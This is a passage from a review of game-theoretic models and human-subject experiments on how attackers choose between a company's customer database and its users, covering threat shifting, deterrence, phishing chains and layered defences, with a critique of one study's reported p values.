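*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) starts with n defenders who each own one target. A successful attack costs the owner v, and protecting a target constantly costs c. The attacker strikes the least protected target, so each defender wants slightly more protection than the others, as in the weakest-target game. This competition stops only when every target is constantly protected, which is an equilibrium if v is at least c.

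This race can be wasteful. Take 20 online shops that would each lose 10 in a successful attack and pay 1 a round for constant protection. In equilibrium, they pay 20 a round between them. Without any protection, they would lose 10 a round, since the attacker strikes only one. Lou and colleagues measure the waste by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost in equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. The ratio is nc/v here, or 2, and it grows with the number of defenders. With five shops there would be no waste, because protecting them all costs less than one successful attack.

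The administrator and the users stop short of 100 percent protection because their attacker can choose not to attack. In the 2017 game, a failed attack costs the attacker money, and once attacks on both targets lose money on average, neither defender gains from more protection. The basic attacker in Lou and colleagues' model gets zero from a failed attack, so it never has a reason to stop. Over-protection by separate defenders is therefore a danger mainly when attackers risk little, which is truer of mass phishing than of break-ins.

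In Lou and colleagues' analysis, the price of anarchy stays within a fixed limit under more general payoffs. If a successful attack can spread from one target to others, defenders may protect too little instead of too much. Protection then not only diverts attackers to other defenders but also makes those defenders less likely to suffer from an attack that starts elsewhere. When attacks spread easily, a moderate number of separate defenders may protect far too little, while a very large number can come close to the best result. When attacks seldom spread, over-protection increases with the number of separate defenders.

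#### When two targets look equally good

Models with one defender usually assume that an attacker who finds two targets equally attractive will pick the one the defender would rather have attacked. Lou and colleagues point out that this assumption makes no sense with two defenders, because each could leave its own target open in the belief that the attacker will choose the other's, and one of them must be wrong. For example, an administrator could neglect the database because he expects thieves to turn to phishing, while customers neglect their own security because they expect thieves to attack the database.

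Gan and colleagues instead assume that each defender expects the attacker to choose, among equally attractive targets, the one that is worst for that defender. Their defenders may protect any target and value the same target differently. Their model therefore fits an administrator whose email filter protects customers better than a model in which everyone guards only their own property. In it, as in Bier and colleagues' model, a company that bears none of its customers' losses could weaken its filter to draw attackers away from the database. The administrator in the 2017 game cannot do this, because enhanced site security covers the database and the users together.

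Gan and colleagues' game may have no exact equilibrium, because a tiny reduction in protection can make the attacker switch targets. They proved that the defenders can still always get as close to equilibrium as they like, so that nobody gains more than a negligible amount by changing strategy. They also proved that a computer can find such a solution efficiently.

An equilibrium can fail to exist when each defensive resource covers a fixed group of targets, as a patrol covers a route. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023) shows that this can happen even in quite restricted games, but that an equilibrium does exist if defenders may cover any part of a group. For an administrator, this flexibility would mean being able to strengthen the database without also strengthening the filter.

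Separate defenders are hard to coordinate through formal rules. Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, looked for such rules and found that none can have all the properties they wanted.

### Companies and customers who share information

A customer's record sits in the company's database whatever the customer does. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar dependence on others' security among people who share confidential documents. Each person starts with one document and gives it to each contact with some probability. The attacker then breaks into one person's system and takes every document stored there, so even perfect security can't keep a person's document safe once others hold copies.

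If the attacker picks a victim at random, people always spend too little on security, because they consider only their own document and ignore the others they hold. De Witte and colleagues' formulas give the size of this shortfall. For example, on a large ring where people pass documents to each neighbour half the time, each person holds three documents on average, including their own, and so considers only a third of the benefit of their spending.

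If the attacker instead chooses the most rewarding victim, people who share little spend too much, because each tries to be a less attractive target than the others. When they share a lot, they again spend too little. Diverting the attacker to someone else helps little if that person probably holds a copy of the same document. A company's database is an extreme case of sharing, which suggests that too little protection is the more likely problem there. But the company, unlike the people on the ring, may also have to pay for what its customers lose.

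#### Competition for customers

de Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, let two firms compete for customers and choose their security before hackers decide whether to attack. Hackers differ in their costs, so better protection drives them away gradually. The number of successful attacks on a firm is

h × (1 − σ)² × n

where h is the hacker's gain per customer, σ the share of attacks that security stops, and n the firm's share of customers. The square reflects two effects. Halving the chance of success halves the damage from a given number of attacks and also halves the number of attacks, so successful attacks fall by three-quarters.

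Protection in this model depends on who pays, unlike in the simultaneous three-player equilibrium, and on how the firm earns its money. Firms that charge a price spend too little on security. A firm with more customers attracts more hackers, which makes its product less appealing and reduces the gain from cutting prices. Better security removes this deterrent and so increases price competition, which firms want to avoid. Firms that earn their money from advertising may spend too much, because security helps them take informed customers from a rival.

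For firms that charge a price, the best fine for a breach is larger than the customers' loss, but this is not so for firms financed by advertising. De Cornière and Taylor also consider customers who take precautions themselves. These precautions deter some hackers and so benefit other customers too.

Better protection can also attract attackers indirectly. In Arce's game, two digital services, such as rival office programs, compete for users while hackers choose which service to attack. The service with better security gains users, which lets hackers operate on a larger scale. More defence can therefore increase the incentive to attack as well as reduce it. Stronger monitoring is worthwhile for a service if the share of hackers who target it exceeds c/(2v), where c is the cost of monitoring and v is the value at stake. With a cost of 1 and a value of 10, the threshold is only 5 percent.

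Whether one customer's precautions encourage or discourage another's depends on what customers gain from taking them. Arce contrasts the free riding in Png and Wang's model with a 2025 model of cloud services by Clement and Arce, in which one user's precautions can encourage others to take more. Cloud users have a private reason to be careful because they have their own profits to protect.

Payments could in principle correct these incentives, with customers who gain most from others' care helping to pay for it. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, proved that no system of taxes and rewards can guarantee the best level of security, voluntary participation and a balanced budget in every case. Anyone who stays out still benefits from the participants' security, which limits what the system can charge those who join. They examined two systems, one that keeps everyone in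 but may run a deficit and another that balances its budget but may drive people out. Unlike a voluntary scheme, a company can refuse an account to anyone who won't accept enhanced security.

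## Experiments from 2017 to 2025 with people in the attacker's role

The equilibrium calculations assume that attackers choose the option with the highest average payoff. To test this, researchers have asked volunteers and security professionals to play the attacker. In the 2017 game, players moved towards less protected targets, as predicted. But many chose users when the database was worth more, and players rarely gave up, even when every attack lost money on average.

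### Twenty rounds against an online shop

For their first experiment, Cui and colleagues recruited 180 people through TurkPrime, a service that finds paid participants online, and 175 finished the game. Each person watched a five-minute video, then played two practice rounds and 20 real ones. Both defenders used enhanced security half the time. The researchers randomly assigned each player to complementing, substituting or nearly independent defences.

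The database was worth $1.17 a round and users $0.50, so trying for the database was the best choice in every round but the last. In the 2,096 rounds that players began without a capability, they chose the database 51 percent of the time, users 43 percent and no attack 6 percent. A player who chose among the three in these proportions and used every capability would average about $0.88 a round, a quarter less than the best strategy earns.

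These figures cover only 130 players. Cui and colleagues excluded another 45 who had at least once obtained a capability and then not used it, although using it was always the best choice. They took this as a sign that these players had misunderstood the instructions. Some may instead have lost their nerve before the riskier step, in which case the analysis omits people who were unusually easy to deter. The exclusion could also distort comparisons between the groups, because it depends on what players did after the random assignment.

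In the last two rounds, fewer players attacked the database and more attacked users or did nothing. Avoiding the database at that stage was partly good planning. Between rounds 3 and 18, the share who chose not to attack rose gradually (p < 0.01). A p value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually count values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

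### Nine combinations of protection

The second experiment had 497 players and 30 rounds. Cui and colleagues used the second version of the game and admitted only people who had correctly answered three questions about the rules. They assigned each player to one of nine conditions. Three repeated the complementing, substituting and independent defences of the first experiment, and the other six varied how often each defender used enhanced security. The payoffs give these averages per round:

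| Administrator enhanced | Users enhanced | Database | Users | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (three conditions) | 50% | $0.33 | $0.25 | Database |
| 90% | 50% | −$0.87 | $0.05 | Users |
| 50% | 90% | $0.33 | −$0.15 | Database |
| 90% | 90% | −$0.87 | −$0.35 | No attack |
| 10% | 10% | $1.53 | $0.85 | Database |
| 10% | 50% | $1.53 | $0.45 | Database |
| 50% | 10% | $0.33 | $0.65 | Users |

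Players shifted between targets in the direction that the payoffs predict. In each of the following comparisons, the best choice changes from the database to users, and Cui and colleagues found that attacks on the database fell:

| Change in protection | p value for the fall in database attacks |
|---|---|
| Administrator at 90% instead of 10%, users at 50% | 0.02 |
| Users at 10% instead of 90%, administrator at 50% | < 0.001 |
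| Administrator at 90% and users at 50%, instead of the reverse | < 0.001 |
| Users at 10% and administrator at 50%, instead of the reverse | 0.01 |

The second line is the clearest case of threat shifting, because the administrator's protection is the same in both conditions. Players attacked the database less often because users had become easier to attack.

Deterrence was much weaker. Players more often chose not to attack when at least one defender had enhanced security 90 percent of the time than when at least one had standard security 90 percent of the time (p < 0.001). But they did nothing in only 595 of 14,413 rounds, or 4 percent, according to the paper's counts, which exclude the first round. If everyone had made the best choice, the share would have been about 11 percent. Only about a ninth of the players faced two defenders with enhanced security 90 percent of the time. Even if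 these players accounted for all 595 rounds without an attack, they still attacked in more than 60 percent of their rounds.

By the same counts, many attacks on the database were ill-judged. The administrator had enhanced security in 49 percent of the 2,281 completed attacks, compared with about 37 percent if players had always made the best choice. Players did avoid a well-protected database when users offered a better alternative, so the most likely explanation is that many kept attacking it when users were well protected too.

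When each attempt to gain a capability cost $0.25, these mistakes reduced players' earnings to about $0.26 a round, less than half of the $0.57 that the best choices would have earned on average. A model that assumes attackers calculate perfectly would therefore predict the direction of threat shifting fairly well, but overestimate both the attackers' income and the administrator's chance of deterring them.

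### How players reacted to the last round

The computer drew the security levels afresh in every round, so the last result held no information about the next one. Players' choices nevertheless varied with what had just happened:

| Last round | Database next | Users next | No attack next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained a capability, administrator standard | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Obtained a capability, administrator enhanced | 69% | 26% | 5% |
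| Failed to obtain a capability | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Attacked the database and won $6 | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Attacked the database and lost $3 | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| Attacked users with standard security | 25% | 72% | 2% |
| Attacked users with enhanced security | 43% | 54% | 3% |
| Did nothing | 33% | 26% | 41% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that players expected each defender to keep the same level of security from one round to the next. Players who had just encountered enhanced site security were more likely to abandon a capability, and those who had just encountered enhanced user security were more likely to turn to the database. If real attackers think this way, an administrator who is seen using enhanced security once may gain some protection for a while.

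However, the counts combine all nine conditions, which alone would produce some of the pattern. Players saw enhanced site security most often in the conditions where the administrator used it 90 percent of the time. They were right to abandon a capability there, because the second step lost $2.10 on average. If players ignored the previous round, tried for the database equally often in every condition, and used every capability outside those conditions but none within them, they would use 96 percent of capabilities after seeing standard security and 60 percent after seeing enhanced security. The actual gap, between 89 and 69 percent, is smaller. Only a comparison within each condition could show how much players reacted to what they had just seen.

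Losing money on the database had no visible effect on whether players attacked it again. They did so 69 percent of the time after losing $3 and 68 percent of the time after winning $6. A company that defeats one attack on its database should not assume that the same attacker will leave it alone.

### Whether substituting defences deter more

The 2017 paper mainly concludes that attackers are more easily deterred when the administrator and the users have enhanced security at opposite times. This timing should not matter to an attacker who maximises the average payoff. Cui and colleagues suggest that it matters to people because it makes them almost certain to find an enhanced defence somewhere. In the first experiment, at least one defender had enhanced security 99 percent of the time under substituting defences and 80 percent of the time under nearly independent ones.

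The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper makes it look. To compare the three groups, Cui and colleagues used an F value, which sets the variation between groups against the variation within them. The p value follows from F and from the numbers of groups and players, and the printed p values are about half of what the printed F values imply:

| Rounds analysed | F | Printed p | p implied by F | Lowest possible p for one planned comparison |
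|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, rounds 3 to 18 | 2.360 | 0.04 | 0.099 | 0.032 |
| First experiment, same rounds in four blocks | 2.447 | 0.04 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| Second experiment, rounds 23 to 30 | 2.41 | 0.047 | 0.093 | 0.030 |

The paper's p value of 0.04 for an F of 2.36 is inconsistent with another of its results. For another test on the first experiment, with the same numbers of groups and players, the paper correctly reports a p value of 0.11 for an F of 2.26, and such a small increase in F can't lower p to 0.04.

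Somebody may have halved the p values, as one does for a one-sided test. This is legitimate when a researcher predicts in advance which of two groups will score higher. It makes no sense for an F test on three groups, which tests for any difference among them, regardless of direction.

The printed values may instead come from a direct comparison of substituting with independent defences. The difference between two groups can't explain more variation than the differences among all three, so the p value would be at least about 0.03, which makes values of 0.04 and 0.047 possible. But three groups form three pairs, and unless the researchers chose this pair beforehand, the usual correction multiplies p by three, to at least about 0.09. The hypothesis they stated for the first experiment, that coordination would affect deterrence, didn't name a pair or a direction.

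A planned, one-sided test is easier to justify for the second experiment, because the first had supplied the prediction. Such a test could give a p value as low as 0.015. However, the choice of rounds weakens this justification. The researchers excluded the last two rounds of the first experiment because people play differently near the end. Yet they found the effect in the last eight rounds of the second, which include the final two. They say they expected the effect to be greatest after players had gained experience, but an analysis of the last ten or fifteen rounds would have fitted that expectation equally well.

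A separate test on all 2,096 choices in the first experiment gave a much stronger result (p < 0.01). This test covers both deterrence and the choice between attacking the database and attacking users. It treats every choice as independent, although each player made about 16. A correlation of only 0.15 between the same player's choices would make the result insignificant. Such a correlation is likely, at least for doing nothing, since players who had just done nothing did so again 41 percent of the time. Players did nothing so rarely overall that a few who did so repeatedly in one group could produce the whole difference.

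The two experiments had results in the same direction, and combining their p values of 0.099 and 0.093 by a standard method gives about 0.05. This evidence is strong enough to justify a new experiment with the groups, direction and rounds fixed in advance, but not to justify asking an administrator to relax security whenever users strengthen theirs.

### Where to put the strongest layer

A later experiment from the same research group tested whether defenders can discourage attackers by rearranging a fixed amount of protection. In *Behavioral Determinants of Target Shifting and Deterrence in an Analog Cyber‐Attack Game* (Kusumastuti, Blythe and colleagues, 2020), 80 players made a total of 1,600 choices between targets with three layers of defence. Players were rewarded if they got through all three layers and penalised if they failed. They lacked some information about the layers. The overall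 chance of success was nearly the same for every target, but the hardest layer could come first, second or third, or all three could be equally hard.

Players preferred targets whose main defence lay further in. They chose targets with three equal layers less often, and targets whose first layer was the hardest least often.

One explanation is anchoring, the habit of starting from the first number one sees and adjusting too little. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through the hardest layer and an 80 percent chance at each of the others. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 percent in any order. Three equal layers give the same result if the chance at each is 68 percent. An attacker who assumes that every layer is like the first would estimate the overall chance as follows:

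| Arrangement | True chance | Estimate from the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest layer first | 32% | 13% |
| Three equal layers | 32% | 32% |
| Hardest layer second or third | 32% | 51% |

This ranking matches the players' preferences. Kusumastuti and colleagues add that people may dislike unknown odds or may treat a failure at the last layer as a near miss that encourages them to try again.

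The result suggests that companies could benefit from making the outside of a system look hard to enter. In the 2017 game, the search for a capability is the first layer, so making it harder might deter people from attacking the database more than the loss of income alone would. But an attacker who spends effort on each step separately has a reason to prefer targets with the hardest layer first, because an early failure wastes less work. Experienced attackers may know this better than the players did. Strong outer protection also does little against an intruder who starts inside, such as one with an employee's login.

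### Long odds and large rewards

Kapadia, Unson and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off between reward and probability more directly in *Behavioral validation for a game-theoretic model of attacker strategic decisions*. They asked 454 American adults whether they would attack in each of 24 scenarios. The targets were "soft", such as public places that are hard to guard, and the scenarios varied the chance of success, the size of the reward and whether the attacker could see that someone was defending the first layer.

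As the game model predicted, people attacked more when the average payoff was high and the first layer was undefended. But they were less likely to attack targets with a large, improbable reward than targets with a smaller, more probable one. People who described themselves as risk-takers attacked more often.

A customer database resembles the large, unlikely prize, and a phishing campaign resembles the small, likely one. The finding supports the view that many people would attack users rather than the database even if both attacks took a single step. But it comes from physical targets and different payoffs, so it can't be used to estimate how much less attractive the database becomes.

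### Why players chose users

Cui and colleagues suggest that players may have attacked users so often because they were risk-averse, were loss-averse, or preferred an attack that takes one step.

Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. It differs from risk aversion in that the size of the possible loss matters, and not just how widely the results vary. In the second experiment, very little of it would be enough to change the best choice. Suppose a player counts each lost dollar as k dollars. With independent defences, both at 50 percent, the values per round are

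database: 1 − 0.67k

users: 0.375 − 0.125k

These are equal when k is about 1.15, so anyone who weights losses more than about 15 percent above gains should prefer users. The database is no longer worth attacking when k exceeds 1.5, while users remain worth attacking until k reaches 3.

Loss aversion could explain why players often attacked users in the first experiment, where doing so carried no penalty. In the second experiment, attacking users could lose money, yet players still chose users in 45 percent of the choices made without a capability, slightly more than the 43 percent in the first. This is only weak evidence against loss aversion, because users were also worth more relative to the database in the second experiment. The players' readiness to return to the database after losing $3 is another reason to doubt that loss aversion explains their choices.

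Attacks on users lose money least often under substituting defences, so neither loss aversion nor risk aversion can explain why those defences would deter more. A player who can attack only users should give up when k exceeds 2.1 under complementing defences, 3 under independent ones and 11 under substituting ones. If the effect is real, people must be reacting to something else, such as the mere thought that someone is on guard.

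Other studies give some evidence that people dislike extra steps. In *Structural Complexities and Dependencies in Layered Security* (2026), 366 people chose between targets with one, two or three layers and the same average payoff. When the layers were independent, people were more likely to choose the target with a single layer. *Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers' Network Exploitation Activities* found that participants in a simulated attack preferred simple options to complex but more reliable ones. In the 2017 game, though, 71 percent of players who had just failed to obtain a capability tried again at once, while 68 or 69 percent started on the database again after a completed attack. If searching had made players impatient, more of them should have given up after a failed search than after a completed attack.

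None of the three explanations accounts for how often players switched targets. The odds stayed the same throughout, so a player with a settled dislike of risk, loss or delay should have kept to one target. Yet players who had just attacked users switched to the database in the next round 34 percent of the time. Some may have been testing both options, reacting to the last result or looking for variety. An experiment to separate the explanations would have to change one feature at a time, for example by offering a one-step attack on the database with the same average income and risk.

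### Attackers with technical skills

Most of these players had no experience of hacking. In 2023 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a programme called ReSCIND to study how people with hacking experience make decisions during attacks, and to find habits of thought that defenders could use to waste an attacker's time. The programme's published results concern risk and loss, but none of its studies repeats the choice between a database and its users.

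IARPA's *Situated Cyber CogVuln Study (PsyCCDef)* (2025) describes a survey of 111 people with a security background, who chose what to do at successive stages of an imaginary attack. They became more risk-averse at later stages, even when the choices were similar. Their aversion to losses also changed with the final goal of the attack. This could explain why players in the 2017 game left about a fifth of their capabilities unused in the second experiment, although that was also the right decision for some of them.

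*A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 17 students with experience of web security or hacking competitions. The students had to break into three websites in turn for promised rewards of $5, $10 and $20. After each success, they could stop and keep their winnings or continue and risk losing everything, but nobody chose to stop.

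Yang and colleagues conclude that curiosity and the challenge may matter more to such people than the fear of loss, though they note that the sums were small. The students may also have been confident that they would succeed. Before the third website, a student had $15 to lose and $20 to gain, so continuing was worthwhile on average if the chance of success was above 43 percent. For someone who gave losses double weight, the threshold was 60 percent. The result therefore rules out only a strong aversion to loss, or a moderate one combined with real doubt about success.

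The same students also searched another website with eight hidden targets. Six of the 17 stopped because they were satisfied with what they had found, and those six found about a quarter fewer targets than the rest. An intruder who is satisfied with an early discovery may likewise miss a more valuable database nearby, which is one argument for planting decoys.

#### Two meanings of loss aversion

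Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to provoke such mistakes in the largest hands-on study in ReSCIND, reported in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*. They gave 61 skilled participants two eight-hour days to break into a simulated company network and steal data. For some participants, they planted misleading files, accounts and commands as triggers. In the later trigger group, about 50 percent of commands went to machines on the route to the target, compared with 68 percent in the control group (p = 0.003). Groups that met the planted material also made less progress, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495).

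One of the most effective planted items was a note, apparently from an earlier attacker, with login details that offered a quick but risky way forward. Beltz and colleagues classify this as loss aversion, reasoning that people take reckless shortcuts to avoid losing progress, but the note's success may show only that people like shortcuts. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (Carney, Hans and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for an attacker who refuses a risky method to avoid losing access. If the term covers both taking the risk and refusing it, an administrator cannot predict from a finding that attackers are "loss-averse" whether they will choose the database or its users.

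IARPA's *ReSCIND Phase 1 CTF* (2025), a more conventional test, reports little loss aversion of any kind among 26 participants in a hacking exercise, but the sample was too small to test many of the programme's hypotheses.

#### Unknown odds

Carney and colleagues argue that most games leave out a further problem for real attackers, who do not know the odds. People tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones, which is called ambiguity aversion. In the 2017 game, players could read the exact frequencies on the screen. A real attacker may know roughly how many people fall for a phishing message but have little idea how well a particular company guards its database. Ambiguity aversion would then push real attackers towards users more strongly than it pushed the players.

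The evidence so far does not show how strong the effect is. Carney and colleagues applied an early model of ambiguity aversion to 29 of the participants in the simulated network and found clear signs of this aversion in only 15 percent of observations. They suspect this is because participants had no reason to fear getting caught.

#### Skill and temperament

If skill removed these habits, results from ordinary volunteers would be a poor guide to how professional criminals behave. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, examined 33 security professionals from the same experiments. Their expertise did not predict which attack techniques they used, but their self-rated appetite for risk did. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about three times as much use of techniques for gaining entry, relative to scouting.

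The statistics do not support this last result well. The number of times people used each technique varied 3.6 times as much as the model allows. Such extra variation makes chance patterns look significant, although Kim and colleagues state that it makes their tests more cautious. The usual correction raises the p value for entry techniques from 0.001 to about 0.09. The lack of a difference between experts and others is also weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, since all 33 people had passed a skills test.

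### Volunteers and criminals

The people in these studies differed from criminals in what they stood to gain and lose, and none of them risked arrest. In the 2017 experiments, the median player was in their early thirties and reported an annual income of $30,000 to $39,999. Average pay was $3.80 in the first experiment and about $3 in the second, including a $1 fee for taking part. The computer counted only a random fifth or quarter of the rounds towards pay, so a $3 loss on the database cost a player an average of 60 cents in real money.

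Low stakes probably made players bolder than criminals would be. The players had also agreed to play a hacking game, in which doing nothing is dull, whereas a criminal who gives up an attack can spend the time on something else. For both reasons, real attackers may be easier to deter than the 4 percent refusal rate implies.

The pay rules may have had the opposite effect, making the database a less attractive target. Cui and colleagues capped total pay at $10, which left room for $9 of winnings, whereas a criminal who steals a valuable database faces no such limit. In the first experiment, a player who always attacked the database could expect to win $5.83 over five paid rounds, but winnings varied so widely that the cap would have reduced some of the highest payouts.

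Replacing imaginary rewards with small real ones seems to matter little. In *Structural Complexities and Dependencies in Layered Security*, people who could earn money chose much the same targets as people who could not. The comparison did not test the effect of a six-figure ransom or a prison sentence.

The skilled samples also include no known offenders. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists students, professional testers, competition players and US Navy technicians. These participants know how to attack a network, but they do it legally, and their ability to hold a security job may set them apart from people who steal data.

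Booth and Reddie (2026) point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that someone who decides not to attack leaves no trace, so crime records can't easily fill the gap. Researchers have set up decoy servers to observe real intruders and test whether warning messages discourage them. Cui and colleagues note that such studies reveal little about who the intruders are or how they decide.

Experiments with people may also be a poor guide to attacks by software. GrammaTech's *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human Pen-Testers to an LLM* notes that few researchers have studied whether AI attackers share human biases. An AI agent that does calculate averages would behave more like the attacker in the equilibrium than the human players did, and would be easier to deter from an attack that loses money.

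## Users as a route to the database, and stolen data as a route to users

Players in these experiments chose between the database and its users, and gains from one target did not help them with the other. Real thieves often attack both in turn. A thief may use an employee's password to open the customer database, and can use the records inside to make a false message to a customer more convincing. When one target leads to the other, protecting either one also changes the other's value to an attacker.

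### Employees as the first step

An employee's login may open every customer's account, while a customer's login usually opens only one. Zhao, An and Kiekintveld (2016), in *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks*, modelled an organisation in which several employees have access to the same "credential", their word for any valuable data or access right. The attacker sends personalised phishing emails to one employee after another and stops on reaching the credential. An employee who receives one falls for it with probability a, and then gives the attacker access with probability k. An employee who spots the trick stays on guard, so the attacker moves on to someone else. The administrator sets how strict each employee's email filter is, knowing that a stricter filter also blocks more genuine mail.

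Let x be the share of malicious emails that get through the filter, c the cost of sending one, and L the value of the credential. The attacker targets an employee only if

x × a × k × L > c

The chance that the attacker eventually gets the credential is

1 − Π(1 − a × k)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all employees worth targeting. This chance does not depend on x, because an attacker whose email the filter blocks can send another. Unless the filter is strict enough to make the attack unprofitable, it only raises the attacker's costs.

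For example, 20 employees can open a database worth $100,000 to a thief. Each delivered email has a 5 percent chance of giving access, and each email costs $500 to prepare. A delivered email has an expected gain of $5,000, so the attack is profitable if more than 10 percent of emails get through. If 20 percent get through, the thief has a 64 percent chance of reaching the database, the same as with no filter at all. If 5 percent get through, the thief does not try. (This assumes that the filter judges every new email afresh. A filter that recognises a repeated attempt would do better.)

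Because the thief needs only one employee, protecting some of them gives less than a proportional share of the benefit of protecting them all. A strict filter for ten of the 20 employees lowers the chance of a break-in from 64 to 40 percent, and extending it to the other ten lowers the chance to zero. An administrator who can't protect everyone with access might do better to give fewer people access.

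#### Stepping stones

The attacker may also begin with someone who has no access to the database. Investigators of long-running attacks typically find that the intruders first got in several steps away from the data they wanted. *Many Phish in the C* (Embrey and Kaivanto, 2018) explains this pattern with a model of how people read email. A recipient may weigh a message carefully, judge it with the usual human biases, act on impulse, or click out of routine. In the model, careful readers almost never fall for a phishing email, while impulse and routine always lead to a click. An outsider can provoke an impulsive click, but imitating a colleague's routine message takes inside information.

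Suppose five of a company's 500 employees can open the customer database, and each employee has a 1 percent chance of clicking on a crude email. The chance that at least one of the five clicks is 4.9 percent, but the chance that at least one of the other 495 does is 99.3 percent. The attacker can then use what they learn from that first victim to make a second message, sent to the five, look like ordinary work. If this message has a 30 percent chance of deceiving each of them, the two stages together succeed about 83 percent of the time.

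The first stage succeeds so often because most employees are not among the five. The second depends on how much the inside information helps. Embrey and Kaivanto rate this only on a scale from low to high, so the 30 percent figure is a guess. If it were 2 percent, the two stages together would succeed less than 10 percent of the time.

Their model also gives reason to doubt the value of the common training in which employees practise telling genuine emails from false ones. People who know they are taking a test read carefully, and careful readers were seldom at risk. Embrey and Kaivanto recommend unannounced tests with varied messages, and a workplace where nobody is criticised for checking a suspicious request.

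#### A person as a capability

The 2017 game has no route from users to the database, and adding one makes deterrence harder. If one in ten attacks on users also produces a capability, and both defenders are enhanced half the time, an attacker who only phishes and uses any capabilities that result earns $0.36 a round. An attacker who searches for a capability directly earns $0.33.

The protection that previously deterred the attacker is no longer enough. When the administrator uses enhanced security 61 percent of the time, a capability is not worth searching for, but one that comes free with a phishing attack is still worth $0.50 to the attacker. Users must then use enhanced security 74 percent of the time, instead of 69 percent, to make attacks on them unprofitable.

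### Attackers who change route

An attacker who fails to get into a company one way can usually try another. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who can reach a single valuable system by several routes. On each route, the attacker has to get past a series of safeguards in order, such as a firewall, a password check and a virus scanner. Every attempt takes time, and failures make the next attempt at the same safeguard less likely to succeed, until that safeguard locks the attacker out. The defender divides a fixed amount of delay among the safeguards. The total is limited because delay also slows down legitimate users.

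If the attack succeeds after time T, the attacker's payoff is e^(−λT), where λ is the rate at which the prize loses value. The same formula gives the chance that the attacker is still undetected at time T if detection is equally likely at every moment.

In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, an attacker can choose between two routes, each protected by one safeguard. An attempt on the first route has an 80 percent chance of success, which drops to 60 percent after one failure. An attempt on the second has a 70 percent chance. The attacker should start with the first route, switch to the second after a failure, and return to the first if that fails too. Switching gives a 94 percent chance of success within two attempts, compared with 92 percent for staying on the first route.

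The gain from planning ahead is small here, but a defender who ignores it can make serious mistakes. Ling and colleagues proved that a defence designed against a "greedy" attacker, who always picks the most promising next attempt, can be arbitrarily bad against one who looks further ahead. A greedy attacker may choose a route for its easy first safeguard and get stuck at the second.

#### The index rule

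Each route has an index, which is the smallest payment the attacker would accept to give up that route for good. The attacker's best plan is always to work on the route with the highest index and to update that index after each attempt. The mathematician John Gittins published this result in 1979 for a general class of problems. Each route's index depends only on that route, so the attacker can find the best plan without considering every possible sequence of attempts, which would take far too long.

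For a single safeguard that never gets easier, the index is

β × p / (1 − β × (1 − p)) × reward

where p is the chance of success on the next attempt, and β = e^(−λ × time per attempt) is the share of value left after it. At that payment, the attacker gains nothing by making one more attempt before accepting.

#### A shared first step

*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) extended the rule to routes that split and rejoin, such as a login that opens several systems, any of which may lead to the database. A safeguard's index then depends on the attacker's past failures at that safeguard and on what lies beyond it, but still not on the alternatives.

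In their example, λ is 1 and the attacker can choose a slow route that takes 2.5 units of time and always works. Its value is e^(−2.5) = 0.082. The alternative starts with a shared first step that takes one unit, always works, and opens 20 further routes. Each of those takes 0.1 units, has a one in ten chance of working, and can be tried only once.

After the shared step, each of the 20 routes has an index of 0.49, far above the slow route's 0.082, so the attacker tries them one by one. There is an 88 percent chance that at least one works. Adding up the value of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

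e^(−1) × Σ 0.1 × 0.9^(j−1) × e^(−0.1j) = 0.176

where j runs from 1 to 20. The chance to fall back on the slow route if all 20 fail raises the total to 0.177.

An analyst who lists the 20 routes separately, as if the attacker had to repeat the first step for each, would count 1.1 units per attempt instead of 0.1. Even an unlimited number of such routes would be worth only 0.048, so the analyst would expect the attacker to take the slow route and get 0.082. An attacker who knows that the first step is shared gets more than twice as much.

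The same calculation for other numbers of routes shows that three are enough to make the shared step the better choice:

| Routes that the shared step opens | Value of starting with it | Attacker's best start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | Slow route |
| 2 | 0.080 | Slow route |
| 3 | 0.099 | Shared step |
| 10 | 0.160 | Shared step |
| 20 | 0.177 | Shared step |

If the shared step is an employee's login, extra protection works best on the login itself. Spreading one more unit of delay over the 20 routes behind the login lowers the attacker's value from 0.177 to 0.140. Putting the whole unit on the login lowers it to 0.082, because the attacker then prefers the slow route. About 0.77 of the unit is enough to cause this switch, and the defender should put the rest on the slow route. A security review that scores attack paths one at a time, without noting how many begin with the same login,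 will underestimate the value of protecting that login.

Tan and colleagues' method found the attacker's best plan in under 15 seconds for each of their test networks, while a standard method failed to finish within 15 minutes. The problem becomes much harder if the attacker has to complete several branches instead of one. Neither paper covers whether the attacker would choose to attack, because an attacker who fails loses only time and there is only one prize. The results help an administrator protect a database against someone determined to reach it, but they don't show when a thief would phish customers instead.

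### Three thefts from 2024 and 2025

#### From logins to databases

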